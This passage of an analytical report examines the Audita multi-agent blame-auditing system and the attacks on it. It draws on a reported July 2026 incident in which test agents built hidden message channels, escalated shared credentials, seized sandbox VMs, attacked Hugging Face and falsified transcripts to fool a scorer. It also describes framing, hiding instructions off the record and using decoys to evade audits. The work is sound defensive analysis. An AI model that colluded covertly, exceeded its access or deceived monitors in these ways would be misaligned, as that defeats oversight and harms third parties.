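A 1-minimal set may still contain a smaller set that works. Suppose resetting one deviation sends a second vehicle into the corridor, and resetting another halts it. The two resets may cancel each other, so removing either alone could change the result while removing both does not. The auditor would have to check the set's smaller subsets before calling it minimal. This problem cannot arise if resetting more deviations never makes the victim pivotal again.

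#### The order of the tests decides who appears

A short search has another weakness when several minimal sets exist. Suppose three agents each ordered an excessive speed, any one order was enough, and the fleet agent kept the second vehicle away, as before. The routing agent is pivotal only if the second vehicle stays away and at least one of the three orders remains in effect.

There are then two minimal sets. One contains only the fleet agent's deviation, so the agent's framing grade is 1. The other contains all three speed orders, so each of those agents gets 1/3.

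If the auditor restores the fleet agent's deviation first, the routing agent is still not pivotal, because every vehicle is driving at a normal speed. The procedure therefore drops the fleet agent and ends with the three speed agents. If the auditor restores the speed orders first, the procedure drops all three speed agents and ends with the fleet agent. Both results are valid certificates, but an interested party that chose the order could choose which agents the certificate names.

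The auditor can repeat the procedure in different orders to look for other sets. Each set gives a minimum grade for its members. For example, an agent in a minimal set of three has a grade of at least 1/3. To find the agent's exact grade, the auditor must rule out every smaller set that includes the agent, which may still require an exhaustive search. Du and Chen note that deciding actual causation is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

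## Which conditions must hold for these attacks to fail, and are they met in practice?

Audita's defences depend on the conditions in the table. Du and Chen name the first three as their main assumptions. Most of the others come from their supplement or from the wording of their theorems. The last is an inference from how the causal calculation works.

| Condition | Guarantee that depends on it | Attack that returns without it | Measured price |
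|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor can re-run the system exactly | Every reported cause made a real difference, and anyone can check a blame-shift certificate | Hide a harmful act in the random variation between replays | Not measured |
| Agents influence each other only through recorded messages | A party that the audit clears had no part in the harm | Give instructions off the record | 0.157 of responsibility invisible with 31% of coordination off the record |
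| Nobody steals a signing key | A principal that kept its duties is never found culpable | Sign a harmful order in the victim's name | Not measured |
| Signatures and hashes are secure | Forged entries change nothing | Insert false entries | Victim framed in all 450 trials without signatures and seals |
| The recorder seals messages before anyone attacks the record | Every deletion leaves a visible gap | Delete a message before the seal | Not measured |
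| Seals identify each author, and most of the seals' keepers are honest | Outsiders can see whose evidence is missing | Erase evidence and deny that it existed | Not measured |
| A breach depends only on the accused's own messages and inputs | Other parties' claims cannot convict anyone | Accuse the victim in a false report | Not measured |
| The victim kept its duties | The victim is never found culpable | Provoke a real breach | Not measured |
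| The reference standard does not already permit the attack | The certificate identifies whoever shifted the blame | Register a policy that contains the attack | Not measured |
| The search can finish | The grades are exact | Add candidates until the search takes too long | About 1 second for 8 candidates, 62 seconds for 14 |
| The record of physical events is accurate | The first screening discards only commands that had no effect | Make a harmful command look as if it had no effect | Not measured |

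Du and Chen write that each of their three main assumptions carries a measured penalty, but their experiments measure it only for the recorded channel. They give a formula for replay and no figure for stolen keys.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

A recent incident provides some evidence on all three conditions. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by giving agents separate tasks in isolated environments. The agents found ways to reach each other and the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models "communicated through unauthorized channels".

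OpenAI let one contractor and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' messages and transcripts over six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Nobody in this incident was trying to frame a rival company, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often the conditions fail in ordinary use, but it shows some of the ways they can fail.

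### Replaying what happened

An exact replay has to run alone on its server, with the same model weights, software versions, settings and random seeds as the original run. Du and Chen could meet these conditions because they ran open-weight models on hardware they controlled.

The live agents would probably have to run under the same restriction, although Du and Chen do not say so. If the warehouse's agents shared a busy server during the incident, their calculations may have been rounded differently than on an idle one, and a replay might not reproduce their messages. Audita treats such a mismatch as a possible sign of tampering and stops the exact check, so an honest operator with a busy server could trigger the warning.

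The physical surroundings are another obstacle. The simulated facility behaves identically every time it restarts, but an auditor can't restart a real corridor. They would have to replay a computer model of it and assume that the worker walks the same way each time.

#### The test for hosted models

Many operators use models that a vendor hosts, and these may give different outputs each time. For such cases, Du and Chen propose a statistical test:

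1. Replay the incident n times as recorded and note how often the harm occurs.
2. Replay it n times with the suspected cause changed and note how often the harm still occurs.
3. Report the cause only if the observed drop in risk is at least d + 2e.

Here d is the smallest drop that counts, which the auditor declares, and

e = √(ln(4/a) / (2n))

where a is the highest acceptable chance of reporting a cause whose true effect is smaller than d. Each of the two observed rates has a chance of at most a/2 of being wrong by e or more, so the test allows for an error of e in both.

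The table uses a = 0.05 and an illustrative d = 0.1. The last column gives the true drop in risk at which the test would report the cause at least 95% of the time.

| Replays of each version (n) | e | Observed drop required | True drop reliably reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The test is better at avoiding false blame than at identifying real causes. Suppose the speed agent's order raised the risk of a near miss from 10% to 30%, so the true drop in risk without the order is 0.2, twice the declared minimum. An auditor who ran 200 replays of each version would report the order as a cause in fewer than 1% of investigations, compared with about 64% for 1,000 replays of each.

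Du and Chen describe a missed cause as an abstention, which they consider safer than a false accusation. But culpability requires a reported cause, so the speed agent would not be found culpable even if it broke the limit. An attacker could exploit this by choosing acts that make harm more likely but not certain. These calculations apply the formula but do not appear in *Audita*.

The limit a also applies to each suspected cause separately. With 14 suspects, the combined limit is 14 × 0.05 = 0.7, although the real chance of a false report should be much lower because the formula is cautious. Dividing a by 14 would reduce the combined limit to 0.05, but with 1,000 replays it would raise the margin 2e from 0.094 to 0.119. An attacker can therefore make the real cause harder to confirm by adding decoys to the list of suspects.

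#### When the model has changed or gone

If the vendor has updated its model since the incident, the test would measure a different system. Du and Chen therefore also report an action-match score, the share of replayed events that match the recorded ones in type, target and settings. A low score suggests that the replay no longer represents the original system.

The score can't recover what the original model would have done, and the company that hosts the model may be a party to the dispute. The speed agent's vendor could retire the model after the near miss, leaving the auditor nothing to test. An operator could guard against this by requiring vendors to deposit a copy of each model with an independent party. Du and Chen do not discuss this remedy.

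Outside investigators faced a similar problem after the July incident. An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, but METR could not query it because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not replay most of them with the original model.

### Messages outside the record

To measure the effect of hidden messages, Du and Chen kept 31% of the coordination between agents out of the log. The audit then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but in 1,200 trials it never assigned too much to any agent. They conclude that hidden messages reduce an audit's coverage but never its soundness.

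Both parts of this result may be too optimistic. The 0.157 figure depends on which messages the experimenters moved, and an attacker would hide the ones that incriminate it. The claim that nobody receives too much blame also fails in the three cases below, which follow from Audita's definitions but don't appear in the paper.

Suppose a fleet agent privately tells the speed agent to break the limit. The speed agent's order is logged, so the audit gives it a degree of 1 and finds it culpable. The fleet agent gets 0 because its instruction is not logged. The speed agent's grade is accurate, since it would still be 1 if the instruction were logged. However, the speed agent's vendor might have to pay for all the damage, while the company that arranged the harm pays nothing.

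Hiding a duplicate proposal can shift blame from one planner to another. Suppose two planners each propose a dangerous speed to a dispatcher, and either proposal would have been enough. Each planner's true degree is 1/2. If the second planner sends its proposal privately, the dispatcher's command can cite only the first. When the auditor removes the first proposal, the command disappears too and the worker seems safe. The auditor therefore assigns the first planner a degree of 1 and the second a degree of 0.

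Audita rejects commands that cite nothing, so if the speed agent acts on a private instruction, it must cite some recorded message as its reason. It could cite the hourly stock count, and this false citation would give the inventory agent a degree of 1 in the simulator.

The inventory agent still would not be culpable, and the first planner would be culpable only if its own proposal broke a duty. The 1,200 trials may not have included incidents like the last two.

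Human supervisors are especially likely to take actions that the record doesn't capture. A supervisor who shouts a warning or pulls a plug has tried to prevent the harm, but the audit would still report a breach if the duty requires a signed halt message. Operators could reduce this risk by connecting emergency switches to the record.

#### Channels that agents made for themselves

The July incident shows that unrecorded channels can arise without the operator planning them. OpenAI's agents had access to a service for installing software packages, and they used it to leave messages for each other. METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on one such message board, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

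One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received work traceable to the coordinator. The incident provides real examples of the hidden instigator, because an auditor who looked only at the agents' individual tasks and actions would have seen many participants but not who had organised them.

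The channel was also hard to recognise. OpenAI dates the first board to May in its technical report on the incident (2026). Some staff noticed agents exchanging messages in May and June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant these exchanges were. After OpenAI restricted the service, agents found another way to leave messages in it.

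Finding one hidden channel does not rule out others. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package service during the period investigated, and METR found that agents also exchanged files elsewhere. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents used ten further websites to communicate, many of them wikis. It seems any service two agents can both read and write to could become a channel, so an operator would need to restrict or record every such service.

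*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that statistically estimates which events influenced which others instead of relying on the agents' own citations. It is designed to keep false alarms about rule violations below a chosen rate even if 20% of events are missing or out of order. That tolerance is based on a model of lost and delayed messages, and an attacker who chose which 20% to hide could do more damage than random loss. Like Audita, the system assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and Alqithami tested it only in simulation.

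### Stolen and shared keys

An attacker with the routing agent's key could frame the agent simply by signing an order that breaks the agent's duties. The order would pass every check, and the audit would find the routing agent culpable. Theorem 1 would not help, because it treats everything signed with a key as the conduct of the key's owner.

Someone who steals a key cannot add a message to a batch that the recorder sealed before the theft, so only messages sealed between the theft and the key's cancellation are in doubt.

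That period could also help a guilty party. The speed agent's vendor might claim that somebody stole its key an hour before the near miss, and the signature would look the same whether or not the claim was true. Both points are inferences from the design. Du and Chen rely on established key management practice and do not propose their own method.

Agents already obtain credentials that nobody meant them to have. OpenAI reports several examples from the weeks around the July incident:

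- Many test environments used the same credential for the package service, and agents used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw.
- In late June, agents used a flaw in the service to turn that shared credential into administrator access.
- In July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board for other agents.
- Two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. If an operator kept a signing key on such a machine, an agent with that control could probably read it.

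OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new test runs by July 6, but the intrusion at Hugging Face took place the following week. Anthropic has disclosed a similar case. ITPro reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a password during a security test in January, used it to gain administrator access to an outside machine, and then collected more credentials.

These credentials gave access to services and did not sign messages between agents, so none of the cases tested Audita's assumption directly. The cases come from two companies' security tests and do not show how common shared credentials are elsewhere. Still, they suggest that operators cannot assume agents' keys are safe just because the agents run in isolated environments.

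Sharing a signing key would make blame harder to assign even if nobody stole the key. Audita defines a principal by its key, so ten agents with one key would count as a single principal. An auditor could establish that one of the ten sent an order but not which one, and a duty that applied to one agent would apply to all of them. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

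An operator could keep each agent's key in a separate device that signs messages for it. A compromised agent could then request signatures but could not copy the key for use elsewhere. The operator would still have to ensure that the device accepts requests only from that agent.

### False records of what happened

Audita's first screening relies on a record of physical events. If the speed agent could alter that record, it might make it appear that a lock had blocked its order. The agent's degree of responsibility would then be 0, even though all its messages were genuine.

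In the July incident, some agents used a similar deception, making their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out subtler cases, partly because they relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents often sided with the agent they were reading about.

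The safest source of evidence about physical events is therefore equipment that no agent in the dispute can control, such as a separate camera or a speed sensor with its own key. This recommendation goes beyond what Du and Chen propose. Such equipment can still be wrong, but an attacker would have to compromise both it and the agent.

### How strong is the evidence for Audita?

The evidence for Audita comes from one preprint. Du and Chen designed the system, its benchmark and the attacks on it, and all the physical incidents were simulated. They released their code and data, so other groups can repeat the tests and try different attacks.

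Du and Chen's benchmark has some basis in real accidents. They collected 42 public records of accidents involving robots and sorted them by causal structure. Eleven involved a single wrong command, eleven a missing safeguard, and seven a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance. The others included failed protections and combinations of faults.

None of the 42 accidents had duplicate causes. Du and Chen acknowledge this and keep the category because legal and causal theory treat it as a hard case. The category also accounts for a good part of Audita's lead. Without it, the average error on the five main types of incident would fall from 0.433 to 0.292 for single-site scoring and from 0.303 to 0.254 for the all-at-once judge, while Audita's would still be 0. Duplicates also belong in the benchmark because an attacker can create them on purpose, even if they rarely occur by accident.

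Some of the live-model comparisons are small. With Llama-3.1-8B, Audita's error was only 0.037 lower than the Shapley value's across 25 incidents. Du and Chen had planned to test a much larger Llama model but lacked the computing capacity. They also report that fixing one fault based on Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much simulated harm as a random fix with the same budget. A comparison with a fix suggested by a language-model judge would be more useful to an operator, because a random fix is easy to beat.

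Audita also covers only harms that happen at a definite moment. If a worker's hearing deteriorates over years of noise, there may be no moment when the alarm condition became true. An operator could create one by setting a limit on total exposure, but the degrees of responsibility would then be hard to interpret. Suppose one agent sends 100 orders that each add a unit of noise, and the limit is reached at 90 units. Staying below it means removing 11 orders, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/11, although nobody else contributed. The search would also have 100 candidates, far more than Audita can handle. This example applies the formula but does not come from Du and Chen.

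The evidence on attacks is even narrower, because Du and Chen derived the framing attacks from their own theorems and left attackers who fall outside their assumptions to future work. A more demanding test would let a separate team choose its own attack methods, including private channels and stolen keys, and measure how often the audit named the wrong party.
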